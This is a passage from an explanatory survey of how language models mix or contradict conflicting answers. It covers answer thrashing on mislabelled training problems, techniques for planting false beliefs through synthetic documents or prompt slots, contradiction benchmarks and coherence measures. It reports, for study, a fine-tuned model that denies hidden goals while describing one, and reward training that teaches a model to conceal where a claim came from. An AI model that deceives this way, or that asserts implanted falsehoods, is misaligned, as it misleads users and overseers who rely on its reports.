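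Jalal-Kamali then looked inside Llama, the only one of the six models suitable for this. The choice here was a different one, whether to answer a request or ask for clarification. Llama asked for clarification on 42 of the 100 ordinary prompts from the set about tone and premise. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which it would do with 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A probe on a much smaller model that hadn't written any of the replies reached 0.72, so part of the signal probably reflects how ambiguous the prompts were.

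To test whether the signal affected behaviour, Jalal-Kamali calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups of prompts and added this direction to the model's activations at various strengths. On 50 prompts not used in the calculation, the unmodified model asked for clarification 40% of the time. The strongest push away from asking lowered this to 0%, and the strongest push towards asking raised it to 86%. Removing the direction from the activations reduced requests for clarification from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 prompts and from 23 to 5 in the other, an effect similar to that of a moderate push away from asking. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

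This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice. It doesn't show that the choice was final before the first word, because the push continued at every token of the reply. It also doesn't show how Llama came to comply and object in the same answer.

### Turning from answering to declining

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, a 2025 paper, argues that a model that answers without first writing out its reasoning must decide whether to refuse before its first word, while a reasoning model can decide at any point as it reasons. The first claim is too strong, because models that answer directly sometimes begin to comply and then decline later in the same reply.

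Replies that start by complying and then refuse seem to be rare in ordinary use. Howard and colleagues used a detector that recognises refusals by their opening words, and 4.3% of the refusals it missed were of this type. The detector missed at most about a fifth of any model's refusals, so if it missed every reply of this type, such replies made up less than 1% of all refusals. However, the models wrote no more than 128 tokens, so the test would have missed any refusal that began later.

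One general explanation from interpretability research, which studies the computations inside models, is that pathways that promote answering and pathways that promote declining can be active at the same time, and the balance between them can change as the text grows. The end of a sentence is a natural place for the answer to change sides, because the next sentence can begin with "However" without breaking the grammar. If the model then says that it shouldn't have started answering, the result is an open reversal rather than a blend of the two responses.

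A model that reasons in writing can change sides before its visible answer begins. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model in Jalal-Kamali's study whose replies included its reasoning. When told to leave ethics out, it mentioned the ethical concern in 83 of 100 cases and set it aside every time, and none of its answers openly challenged the instruction. Reasoning doesn't always settle a conflict this neatly. In answer thrashing, the model swings back and forth between answers.

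## When a trained-in answer conflicts with reasoning or evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 follows one conflict almost from end to end, from a mistake in the training data to a contradictory final answer. In the triangle problem described earlier, where S is the area, the algebra comes down to

−½ · S = −12

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The published transcript omits parts of the reasoning, but the main steps are clear:

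1. The model writes S = 48 straight after this equation, ticks it, and remarks that the result is interesting.
2. It multiplies −12 by −2, gets 24, and accepts 24.
3. It gives the final answer as 48 cm², then adds, "I keep writing 48 by accident."
4. It apologises, repeats 48, and corrects itself to 24 in capital letters.
5. It suggests that a demon has possessed it, decides to accept 48, changes to 24, and goes back to 48.
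6. In the closing lines it derives S = 24 once more, then puts 48 in the box for the final answer.

Here 24 corresponds to A in the Moon example, 48 to D, and the closing lines to B. The earlier reasoning repeatedly treats 48 as a mistake. Someone who read only the closing lines would see a correct derivation followed by a different number, with no explanation.

### How a wrong label can reward a contradiction

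A mathematics problem used in reinforcement learning usually comes with a label, which is the answer the grader treats as correct. Here the label was wrong, and the model was rewarded for answering 48. Anthropic often found answer thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and had seen similar episodes while training Claude Opus 4.5. It attributes the thrashing to a conflict between the rewarded answer, which the model had memorised, and the model's correct reasoning. The evidence linking wrong labels to thrashing is a pattern across transcripts, not an experiment that deliberately mislabelled some problems and compared the results.

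The formula for the best policy shows why a wrong label could favour a contradiction. Suppose the reward is 1 for 48 in the box and 0 for anything else, whatever the derivation says. With β at 0.1 and invented starting probabilities, the ideal trained model would behave like this:

| Derivation | Boxed answer | Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 0 | 98% | 0.2% |
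| 24 | 48 | 1 | 0.5% | 24.9% |
| 48 | 48 | 1 | 1.5% | 74.8% |

Both replies with 48 in the box earn the same reward, so the contradictory one remains a third as common as the consistently wrong one. If the model were better at algebra and produced a false derivation only 0.1% of the time before training, the contradictory reply would make up about 83% of its answers after training. So if the reward ignores the derivation, a model that is good at algebra may contradict itself more often after training on a wrong label than a model that is bad at it. This follows from the formula, but Anthropic did not test it.

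The formula may explain the final contradiction, but not why the model switches between 24 and 48. One possibility is that the most likely answer depends on the text just before it. After "(−12)(−2) =", the most likely next number is the product. After "the area of the triangle is", it may be the memorised answer. The transcript fits this only roughly. The model gives 24 in the line with the multiplication and 48 in many of the lines that state an answer, but the first 48 comes straight after the equation, and some of the lines that state an answer give 24.

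Longer reasoning might make the right answer more likely to appear somewhere without making the final answer any better. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of writing 48 each time it states the answer, even after noticing the mistake. After ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one was correct. But the final answer is another attempt, with the same 90% chance of being 48.

### Signs of a memorised answer

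Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations for this transcript, looking for features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can associate with a concept or a particular output. Using an attribution graph, which estimates how features contribute to the next token, Anthropic traced the answer 48 back to a "say 48" feature. This feature was active during the problem statement, before the model had derived anything.

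A second method, using an activation oracle, gave a similar result. An activation oracle is a model that translates another model's activations into ordinary language. It produced descriptions such as "the standard answer is 48" when applied to a token in the problem statement.

These results and the wrong label make memorisation a convincing explanation for this transcript, but they don't show how the memorised answer overrode the computed one. A stronger test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and check whether the model then puts 24 in the box.

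### Apparent distress and the welfare question

The transcript also reads as distressed, and Anthropic found several emotion-related features active in similar episodes. One represented panic and anxiety, and another represented self-deprecating remarks about slips such as typos. A third, related to frustration, was active in only some of the episodes.

None of these features is specific to a conflict between two answers. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. The frustration feature was active when the model tried to evaluate an integral and kept arriving at I = I, with no rival answer involved. The company estimated that the panic feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, excluding spurious activations. That figure is therefore not an estimate of how often answer thrashing occurs.

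Anthropic discusses the behaviour in its assessment of model welfare. The company considers it possible, but uncertain, that welfare applies to Claude. In an interview before release, one instance of the model generated the argument that, if it has experiences, a conflict between what it computes and what it is compelled to do could be a bad one. Anthropic considers such interviews imperfect evidence. It didn't expect this kind of distress to arise appreciably often outside training.

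### Answer thrashing in later models

In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that answer thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. This implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. The panic feature was active in about 15 times as many episodes, though the two estimates may not use exactly the same sample.

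The model also thrashed over things like variable names in code, so wrong labels were not always the cause. Anthropic now suggested that memorised sequences in general, not only memorised answers, could cause the behaviour. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on the card, describes the two published examples. In one, the model kept writing 81.0 mW when its reasoning led to 405 or 810 mW. In the other, it kept writing "UseFieldNameByDefault" in place of "UseDefaultIfEmpty".

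The second example shows that answer thrashing doesn't always involve two incompatible claims. A wrong variable name can break a program, but it isn't a competing answer to a factual question. Some episodes are more like a repeated slip of the tongue than a conflict between objectives.

The model usually recovered and gave the correct response or completed the task, which suggests that the pull of the wrong word often weakens, unlike in the calculation with a constant 90%. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty result, such as an empty list. Anthropic averaged the model's activations over 40 examples and found that representations of stubbornness and outrage rose sharply at the first wrong word, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal on recovery. Representations of calm and contentment showed the opposite pattern.

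In later system cards, Anthropic tracks a broader behaviour, sustained uncertainty. It graded the emotional tone of training transcripts for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and found it more negative than for earlier models over the first 80% of this stage of training. It attributed this mainly to more episodes in which the model expressed sustained uncertainty while reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) defines the behaviour as committing to an answer and then changing it at least ten times in one episode. The rate never exceeded 4% for Opus 5, but exceeded 10% early in this stage of training for Opus 4.8. These rates are hundreds of times higher than the estimate for answer thrashing because they include repeated changes of mind from any cause.

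In one probability problem, Opus 5 found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5, and changed its mind 30 times before committing to one. This differs from the triangle problem, where the model had worked out the answer but failed to write it. In the probability problem, it could have given a qualified answer explaining which reading of the problem led to which number.

By September, the rate of sustained uncertainty had fallen further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports the lowest rate among the models compared. Responses with many reversals were three to five times as likely to express distress. About 1% of the distress came from broken or impossible tasks, and the rest came from tasks that were hard to do or to verify. If mislabelled problems count as broken tasks, wrong labels explain very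 little of this model's distress. They could still explain more of the swinging, which is measured separately.

These figures describe behavior during training, mostly in the model's reasoning, and don't measure how often the final answer contradicts itself. The 0.01% figure includes episodes that ended in a correct or empty answer, so answer thrashing should produce blended answers even less often.

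### False facts trained in through documents

A wrong label can leave a model with a single memorised answer. Researchers have also tried to train in a whole false account of the world, so that the model uses it in many different situations. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of doing this, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B:

- Prompting: the researchers tried 20 system prompts that argued for the false fact and kept the most convincing one.
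- Model editing: they changed the parts of the network associated with individual statements.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning: they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. Others were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it actually follows an inverse square law).

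For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, partly to settle its consequences. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the length of a year might change unless something else preserved it. A model trained only on the claim itself might combine the new law with the old consequences, and could then give contradictory answers. The researchers found that model editing often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent set of beliefs. They did not measure whether this made individual replies contradictory.

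Slocum and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of behaviour and internal activity, and measure its depth in three ways. First, they test whether the model applies a false claim it was trained on when nobody asks about it directly. A model trained to believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they challenge the belief by telling the model that its training included something false, asking it to criticise a text that assumes the claim, or having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Third, they check whether the model's activations for the false claim resemble those for true statements.

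| Method | Applied in related tasks | Survived challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly | Poorly |
| Model editing | Poorly | Poorly |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly | Mostly, except for some egregious facts |

Replies that gave both the true and the false version of a fact mostly don't show up in these results. An AI judge decided which version each reply fitted better. If the answer was ambiguous, the researchers skipped the question or discarded the reply. For events after the model's knowledge cutoff, they also left out refusals, which made up 20% of the fine-tuned model's replies to open-ended questions.

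Suppose that, out of 100 replies about baking, 60 give 450°F, 20 give 350°F and 20 assert both. Discarding the mixed replies gives a belief rate of 75%, the same as if 75 replies had given only 450°F and 25 only 350°F. If the judge assigned some of the mixed replies to one side instead, the rate would change but still not show that they were mixed. A high belief rate therefore limits how often the model gives the true version on its own, but we can infer little from it about how often the model mixes the two.

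The researchers noticed one inconsistency. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like the fine-tuned models that contradict themselves across samples, it gave a clear answer to each prompt rather than a compromise.

Whether a model can check a fact may help explain why synthetic documents usually produced a stable answer while a wrong label made the model swing between answers. Opus 4.6 could recompute the triangle's area at any point in its reasoning, but a model can't calculate what a golfer decided in 2022, so it has little evidence against thousands of consistent training documents. When the researchers implanted facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the beliefs were robust to longer reasoning. The inverse cube law contradicts much of what a model can derive or remember, and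 beliefs that contradicted basic world knowledge were also the most fragile. This explanation is tentative because the experiments varied how plausible the facts were without separately varying whether the model could check them.

Real training data often contains conflicting claims, unlike the invented documents, which all agreed. Earlier work cited by Slocum and colleagues suggests that models favour the claim that appears more often or whose source looks more trustworthy. Either tendency would lead a model to choose one claim rather than mix the two.

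### False facts supplied in the prompt

A false fact in the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, just as a false document pasted in by a user would. In the prompting experiments, Llama used the supplied fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. If it used the false fact in one turn and rejected it in a later one, the change could be an open correction rather than a blend of the two conflicting answers.

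Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to treat anything in a marked slot in its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in the slot, and then tested the model with facts it had not seen in training.

The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that use the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

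When the original model went along with the false fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, and the measure counts such a response as a failure. The low starting figure therefore doesn't mean that the model usually rejected the fact. For example, "According to the facts provided, no crewed landing took place in 1969" would fail, although the attribution makes it compatible with a statement that NASA's records show otherwise. Training that removes attributions could turn some coherent answers into blends if the model still mentions the true version. It could also produce an answer that gives only the false version, which is what the researchers wanted.

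They then added reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted as though the fact were true and did not name the prompt as the source in its reasoning or answer, and 0 otherwise. After this training, the model also named the prompt as the source less often in other tests. A confident false answer earns more reward than one that discloses the conflict, even though disclosure would help a reader most. This was deliberate, because the goal was to create false beliefs for safety tests.

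At least one of the published responses mentions both versions. The model asserted the false fact as established knowledge, invented an authority to support it, and dismissed the true fact as outdated. This response is false, but it is not a blend in the strict sense, because the model reconciled the two versions by claiming that the false one had replaced the true one. A similar response about the Moon landing would be "People used to think that Apollo 11 landed in 1969, but historians have since shown that it did not."

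The researchers also tested conversations in which the user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources disagreed. They counted the conversations in which the model still asserted the false fact at the end. The trained model kept asserting the false fact more often than the original model with prompting alone, but less often than models trained on documents about that particular fact. The measure doesn't distinguish a clean retraction from a final reply that asserts both versions.

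Sutradhar and Roger looked for a hidden conflict with a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model's intermediate activations point towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while the model answered. In the original model, these words came up much more when the supplied fact was false than when the prompt contained no fact. In the trained model, false facts in the slot gave much the same result as true ones. This suggests that training did more than remove expressions of doubt from the model's answers. But the test measures signs of falsity in general, so it could miss a stored memory of the true fact that isn't associated with such words.

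Ordinary documents don't appear in a marked section of the prompt, and Luo and colleagues found that models often don't disclose when they disagree with a document. The original Qwen3-8B attributed supplied facts far more reliably, perhaps because the prompt explicitly presented them as facts. The judge also counted attributions in the model's reasoning, which a user might never see, so a model could identify a claim's source there and still omit it from the answer.

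## How blends are detected and how often they occur

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often language models blend two conflicting answers in ordinary use. Researchers have counted contradictions within single answers, sorted replies to conflicting instructions by type, and compared many answers to the same question. These measurements put some limits on how common blends are, but none counts blends exactly as defined here.

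### Contradictions within one answer

The most direct count comes from PatternEval, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026. It has 2,415 prompts, each pairing an image with a task such as reading a chart, finding an object or solving a science problem. An AI judge, Seed-2.0-Pro, reads each answer alongside the image and checks for four faults: contradiction, needless repetition, reasoning that should have been left out of the final answer, and "performative reasoning", which looks like an argument but doesn't support the conclusion.

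The test for contradiction is roughly the definition of a blend given at the start, and the judge has to identify the two conflicting passages. Its instructions describe four forms:

- two final conclusions, such as naming an artefact as one kind of bronze vessel at the start and another kind at the end
- incompatible properties of one object, such as calling a function odd and later calling it even
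- two values for one quantity, such as a total of six circles followed by a list of three on the left and four on the right
- working that leads to one result and a final answer that gives another, such as deriving x = 3, checking it, and then answering x = 5

B would count as a contradiction under this test, and so would the closing lines of the triangle transcript, where the model derives 24 but puts 48 in the box. The instructions exclude mistakes that the model corrects, hedges such as "possibly", claims that hold under different stated conditions, and answers that are simply wrong. These exclusions separate blends from qualified answers and ordinary errors.

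Wang and colleagues tested 25 models with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. They judged only the final answer. These are the contradiction rates for some of the models:

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.7% | 0.2% |
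| GPT-5 Nano | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Across all 25 models, the average rate of self-contradiction was about 3.3% without thinking and 2.2% with it. Leaving out the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, lowers these averages to about 2.3% and 0.9%. Thinking usually lowered the rate, but three models contradicted themselves more often with it.

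These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that provoke faults. They also paid extra attention to difficult answers written without thinking, which may exaggerate the difference between the two modes.

The prompts don't set up a conflict between objectives, either. A model that counts six circles and then lists seven has probably just miscounted. PatternEval measures contradictions from any cause, and those that come from conflicting objectives could be a small part of the total.

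One rule works in the opposite direction, because the judge counts a contradiction inside leaked working only as leaked working. An answer that visibly swung between A and D would usually fall under this rule. Leaked working appeared in 12.75% of answers on average, compared with 2.74% for contradictions, so a fair number of contradictions could be missing from the second figure.

### How accurate the contradiction counts are

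Wang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 2,500 separate answers and compared it with four other AI systems. They scored each system by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that have the fault) with recall (the share of faulty answers that the system flags).

| Fault | Range of F1 scores |
|---|---|
| Leaked working | 90–95% |
| Repetition | 82–88% |
| Contradiction | 56–62% |
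| Performative reasoning | 42–64% |

A judge can often spot leaked working and repetition from the wording. But to find a contradiction, the judge has to compare the meaning of two passages that may be far apart, and sometimes also look at the image.

Seed-2.0-Pro had the best F1 score for contradictions, at 62.5%. Human labels agreed with about 54% of its contradiction flags, which, given the F1 score, implies that it found about 75% of the contradictions. If the 54% and 75% figures held on the benchmark, the true contradiction rate would be about 0.7 times the reported one. They may not hold, because the researchers filled the test set with difficult and faulty answers. In a cleaner set, false alarms would make up more of the flags.

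False alarms can't be very common on good answers, because Seed-2.1-Pro with thinking had a contradiction rate of only 0.05%, or about one answer in the whole benchmark. The judge comes from the same family of models, which might have lowered that rate. Still, the strongest models seem to rarely contradict themselves in a final answer, even on these prompts. A difference between 0.2% and 0.4% is only a handful of answers and means little with a judge of this quality.

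### Replies to conflicting instructions

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee and colleagues instead began by giving models conflicting personas. Their eight pairs included the buyer and the seller, a conservative and a progressive, and a strict Kantian and a utilitarian. For each pair, five small and mid-sized models answered 20 questions, ten leaning towards each persona. The researchers presented the personas in three ways and in both orders, and sampled each answer three times. An AI judge labelled the form of each reply and scored its position from −2 (fully the first persona) to +2 (fully the second).

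Dominance by one persona was the most common result, followed by compromise and then separation. Very few replies were labelled "unresolved", the residual category, but this does not necessarily mean that contradictory replies were very rare, because the published instructions to the judge do not list "unresolved" as an option. A judge that followed them would have had to give a reply like B another label, most likely compromise.

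Most of the compromises could be coherent. One pair combined an analyst who reports exact figures with someone who explains things in plain language. A reply can do both by giving one important figure and then explaining it in everyday words. This pair produced 954 of the 4,348 compromises, the most of any pair. The Kantian and utilitarian personas are harder to reconcile. Asked whether it is acceptable to lie to save several lives, the Kantian persona has to say no, while the utilitarian persona would usually say yes. That pair produced 282 compromises, which seem more likely than most to include blends, but the researchers didn't check them for contradictions.

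Whether a middle position exists doesn't fully explain how often the models compromised. A buyer and a seller can always meet at a halfway price, yet this pair produced only 136 compromises, the fewest of any pair.

Many compromises favour one side, with 35% overall having position scores away from the midpoint. Among buyer–seller compromises, 62% leaned towards the buyer and only 7% towards the seller. For this pair, the researchers could also check the position scale without a judge, by dividing the price in a counter-offer by the asking price. The average ratio was between 0.58 and 0.74, depending on the model, when the prompt assigned only the buyer persona, and between 0.84 and 0.96 when it assigned only the seller persona.

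How far a compromise leans toward one side doesn't determine whether it is coherent. A score of 0, the midpoint, could come from a careful reply that gives equal weight to both sides or from one that asserts two incompatible things.

All five models recognised the conflict more often when asked directly than they stated it in ordinary replies. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which recognised it in nearly every direct check but rarely stated it otherwise.

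*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between detecting conflicts and telling the user about them. Its prompts contained conflicts over content, format and style. One asked for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average F1 score of 87.3% when asked whether a prompt contained a conflict. When given a prompt with a conflict to follow, it told the user about the conflict in only 45% of cases. When a prompt contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time.

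A reply that openly states the conflict usually isn't a blend, so these figures set an upper limit on blending. The limit is far too high to be useful, because many of the other replies may have followed one instruction and ignored the other. A five-sentence email, for example, breaks the second instruction without contradicting itself.

### Contradictions between answers

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, measured whether a model contradicts itself from one answer to the next. They wrote 175 questions and sampled 20 answers to each from every model. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the 20 answers side by side and sorted them into groups, putting compatible answers together. If a share p_k of the answers falls into group k, the model's incoherence on that question is

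H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

This is the entropy H of the groups, in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible, about 0.20 if one answer contradicts the other 19, and log 2, or 0.69, if the answers split evenly between two positions. The maximum is log 20, about 3.0, when every answer is in its own group. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions, which is 2 for the even split.

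Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing. For blend detection, two answers with different content can share a group if one person could sincerely hold both views.

A coherent model can also give varying answers if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. In one earlier test, GPT-4o had to choose which country's citizens to save. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) added a neutral option, the model chose it every time. Graham and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by writing short, clear questions with high stakes or an obvious answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They also let models answer in their own words, so a model that always declined to choose would count as consistent.

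The 16 ordinary chat models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow datasets that other researchers had used to study misbehaviour. One dataset consisted of code with undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuning raised average entropy by between 0.10 and 0.85 nats. The model trained on insecure code reached 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions per question. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities.

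We would expect this if fine-tuning left the model with a mixture of its old and new behaviour. Two of the least coherent models also got worse at a test of school mathematics: the one trained on insecure code lost 16 percentage points, and the one trained on exploiting scoring rules lost 20. Their contradictions may therefore partly reflect a general loss of ability. Other fine-tuned models were also less coherent than ordinary ones, but their scores on this test did not fall.

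When the researchers added an equal number of ordinary examples to the training data of two models trained on politically slanted economics answers, the entropy returned to about its original level, even though a second kind of data might be expected to make answers more varied. With ordinary examples, a model can learn which prompts call for ordinary answers, so it doesn't have to mix the two behaviours. That explanation is an inference, and the researchers ran only a few such trials. Adding written reasoning to the training answers of three other models lowered their entropy by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, which wasn't enough to return it to its original level.

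### Why entropy misses blends

The judge in this experiment compares answers and isn't instructed to check for contradictions within an answer. A model that always returned B would therefore score zero, as it would with semantic entropy. Graham and colleagues define two answers as incompatible if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. The zero score is slightly at odds with this definition, because nobody could sincerely stand behind even one copy of B.

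The measure can miss a contradiction within a single reply. In one published example, the researchers asked the model trained to exploit scoring rules whether it had any goals its developers hadn't intended. It denied having hidden goals, then described an internal protocol that sometimes led it to put user engagement ahead of accuracy. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the reply adds to the entropy only if it conflicts with other replies to the same question.

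Graham and colleagues suggest that the model's original tendency to sound harmless may combine with its new training to produce respectable-sounding excuses for bad behaviour, which would be a mechanism for blending. They also say that this reply might be better described as deception, and they did not examine the model's internal activations to find out which description fits.

In a further experiment, they asked 20 factual questions in three versions, one neutral and two with an irrelevant cue. For one question, the cue was whether the user hoped the answer was yes or no. If G is the group that an answer falls into and V is the version of the question, the total entropy splits into two parts:

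H(G) = I(G; V) + H(G | V)

I(G; V) is the variation associated with the cue, and H(G | V) is the variation among answers to the same version. Every ordinary chat model took the same position in all 60 answers on at least 17 of the 20 questions. In models whose answers varied a lot, the cues explain little of the variation, because most of it was among answers to the same version. These results are fairly weak evidence about the conflict between accuracy and agreement, because only some of the cues concerned the user's wishes.

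The choice of measure can reverse a result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) defined incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between its answers, and reported that this share grows as models get larger. Graham and colleagues point out that a model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum score of 1 on this measure, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. When they applied four other measures, including entropy, to the same data, the largest model in every family they tested was less incoherent than the smallest.

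### Contradictions between answers to related questions

A model can answer a question the same way every time and still contradict its answer to a related one. For *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 case files, each with facts, rules and several connected questions. For each question, the model had to decide whether the facts proved a statement, disproved it or left it open. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then tested the facts and answers together.

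Five open models answered sets of about five questions without step-by-step reasoning. They got between 74% and 80% of the individual questions right, but only 46% to 56% of the sets had answers that could all be true together. If errors were independent, a model with 80% accuracy would get all five questions right only 33% of the time, so some sets must have contained wrong answers that were compatible with the rest.

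A solver could also check the claims within a single answer. It would reject B immediately if given both halves as logical statements and the fact that 20 July 1969 was in 1969. Translating the answer into logical statements is the difficult part. Salla and colleagues had a language model do this, and people who checked a sample judged about 93% of the translations accurate. Their experiment allowed only one label per question, so a model couldn't have affirmed and denied the same statement, as B does.

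### How far AI judges agree

AI judges tend to agree more on broad distinctions than on fine ones. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Lee and colleagues compared five judges on 120 replies. The average kappa was 0.84 for the position score and 0.62 for the form of the reply. One judge labelled 47% of the replies as keeping the personas separate, while the other four each gave that label to between 18% and 24%.

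When a different judge classified all the replies, the shares of dominance and compromise hardly changed. But that judge placed 54% of the compromises away from the midpoint, compared with 35% for the main judge. Many compromises seem to lean one way, but the exact share is uncertain.

In Jalal-Kamali's experiments, agreement (kappa) was 0.90 on whether a model resisted an instruction or complied with it, but 0.41 on which of three ways it complied. Agreement would probably also be lower on whether a compromise is contradictory or coherent than on whether an answer is a compromise at all, because the distinction is finer.

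Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues chose their main judge because it usually agreed with the majority of the other AI judges, but all of them could make the same mistakes. Graham and colleagues tested their judge on 87 invented sets of answers whose correct grouping they knew, and it grouped every set correctly. This is good evidence that it can sort different answers into groups, but not that it would notice a contradiction within a single answer.

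Another way to test a judge is to plant a known flaw. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to write pairs of conversations about the same document, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. One of the seven types of flaw was self-contradiction, in which a later turn conflicts with an earlier correct claim by changing a qualifier or reframing the claim. A judge got credit only if it chose the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw.

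The weaker judges among the 21 overused the label "evasion". The weakest applied it 42 percentage points more often than it should have, mostly in place of labels for unnecessary refusals and failures to ask for clarification. With such a judge, a low count for another fault may reflect the judge's labeling more than the answers. Better instructions may not fix the problem, since four rewritten prompts failed to bring Claude Opus 4.7 up to the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6.

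Detection results also depend on which model wrote the flaws. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it wrote the conversations itself, but seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them. A test in which the same model inserts and detects contradictions could therefore overstate that model's ability to find them in other models' answers.

### How the measures would score a blending model

Suppose four models answer the Moon question many times, and the judges make no mistakes. One model always returns B. Another returns A or D with equal probability. The other two, one that gives a qualified answer and one that blends only some of the time, show how the measures handle those cases.

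| What the model does | Contradiction rate (Wang and colleagues) | Form of reply (Lee and colleagues) | Entropy (Graham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives B | 100% | Probably compromise | 0 |
| Gives A or D on a coin flip | 0% | Dominance, half for each side | 0.69 |
| Always gives the same qualified answer | 0% | Probably separation | 0 |
| Gives A or B on a coin flip | 50% | Half dominance, half probably compromise | 0.69 |

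The model that always blends scores as coherent on entropy as the one that always gives a qualified answer. The model that alternates between A and D has a perfect score on contradiction rate, although half of its users get a false answer. Labels for the form of a reply do separate these models, but they would put B in the same category as a sensible halfway price. Average position scores would be even less informative, since always giving B and alternating between A and D could both average 0.

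Researchers can therefore infer little from the low entropy of ordinary chat models about how often they blend, or from their low contradiction rates about whether they would give the same answer tomorrow. To measure both, researchers could sample many answers to each question, check each answer for internal contradictions, and group the coherent ones. They would also need to ask the same questions without the conflicting instruction or document to see how many of the contradictions came from the conflict.

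Such an experiment would need a lot of samples. If 1% of a model's answers to a question were blends, 20 samples would have only an 18% chance of including one. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 samples. The best judge of contradictions often raised false alarms, so a person would probably have to read every answer it flagged.

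## How a blend differs from calibrated uncertainty

A model that isn't sure whether something happened can say "It probably happened" without contradicting itself. This is a qualified answer rather than a blend, but the two are easy to confuse because both give some weight to each side. The mathematics of forecasting distinguishes them if the answers can be read as probabilities.

### Calibration and the Brier score

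*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration with a weather forecaster, an example inspired by the statistician A. P. Dawid. It should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage, so checking calibration takes many forecasts.

The Brier score applies to each forecast separately. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 0.7 and the forecaster reports q, the expected loss is

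0.7 · (1 − q)² + 0.3 · q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

| Reported probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true chance gives the lowest expected loss. In this example, reporting 50% raises the expected loss by 0.04 and false certainty raises it by 0.09, so the score penalises both excessive hedging and overconfidence.

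### Why contradiction is a different fault

Suppose the forecaster gives one probability to a claim and another to its denial, and we add the two losses. Exactly one of the two statements is true.

| Probability of claim, of denial | Loss if the claim is true | Loss if it is false | Expected loss at a true chance of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
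| 0.7, 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |
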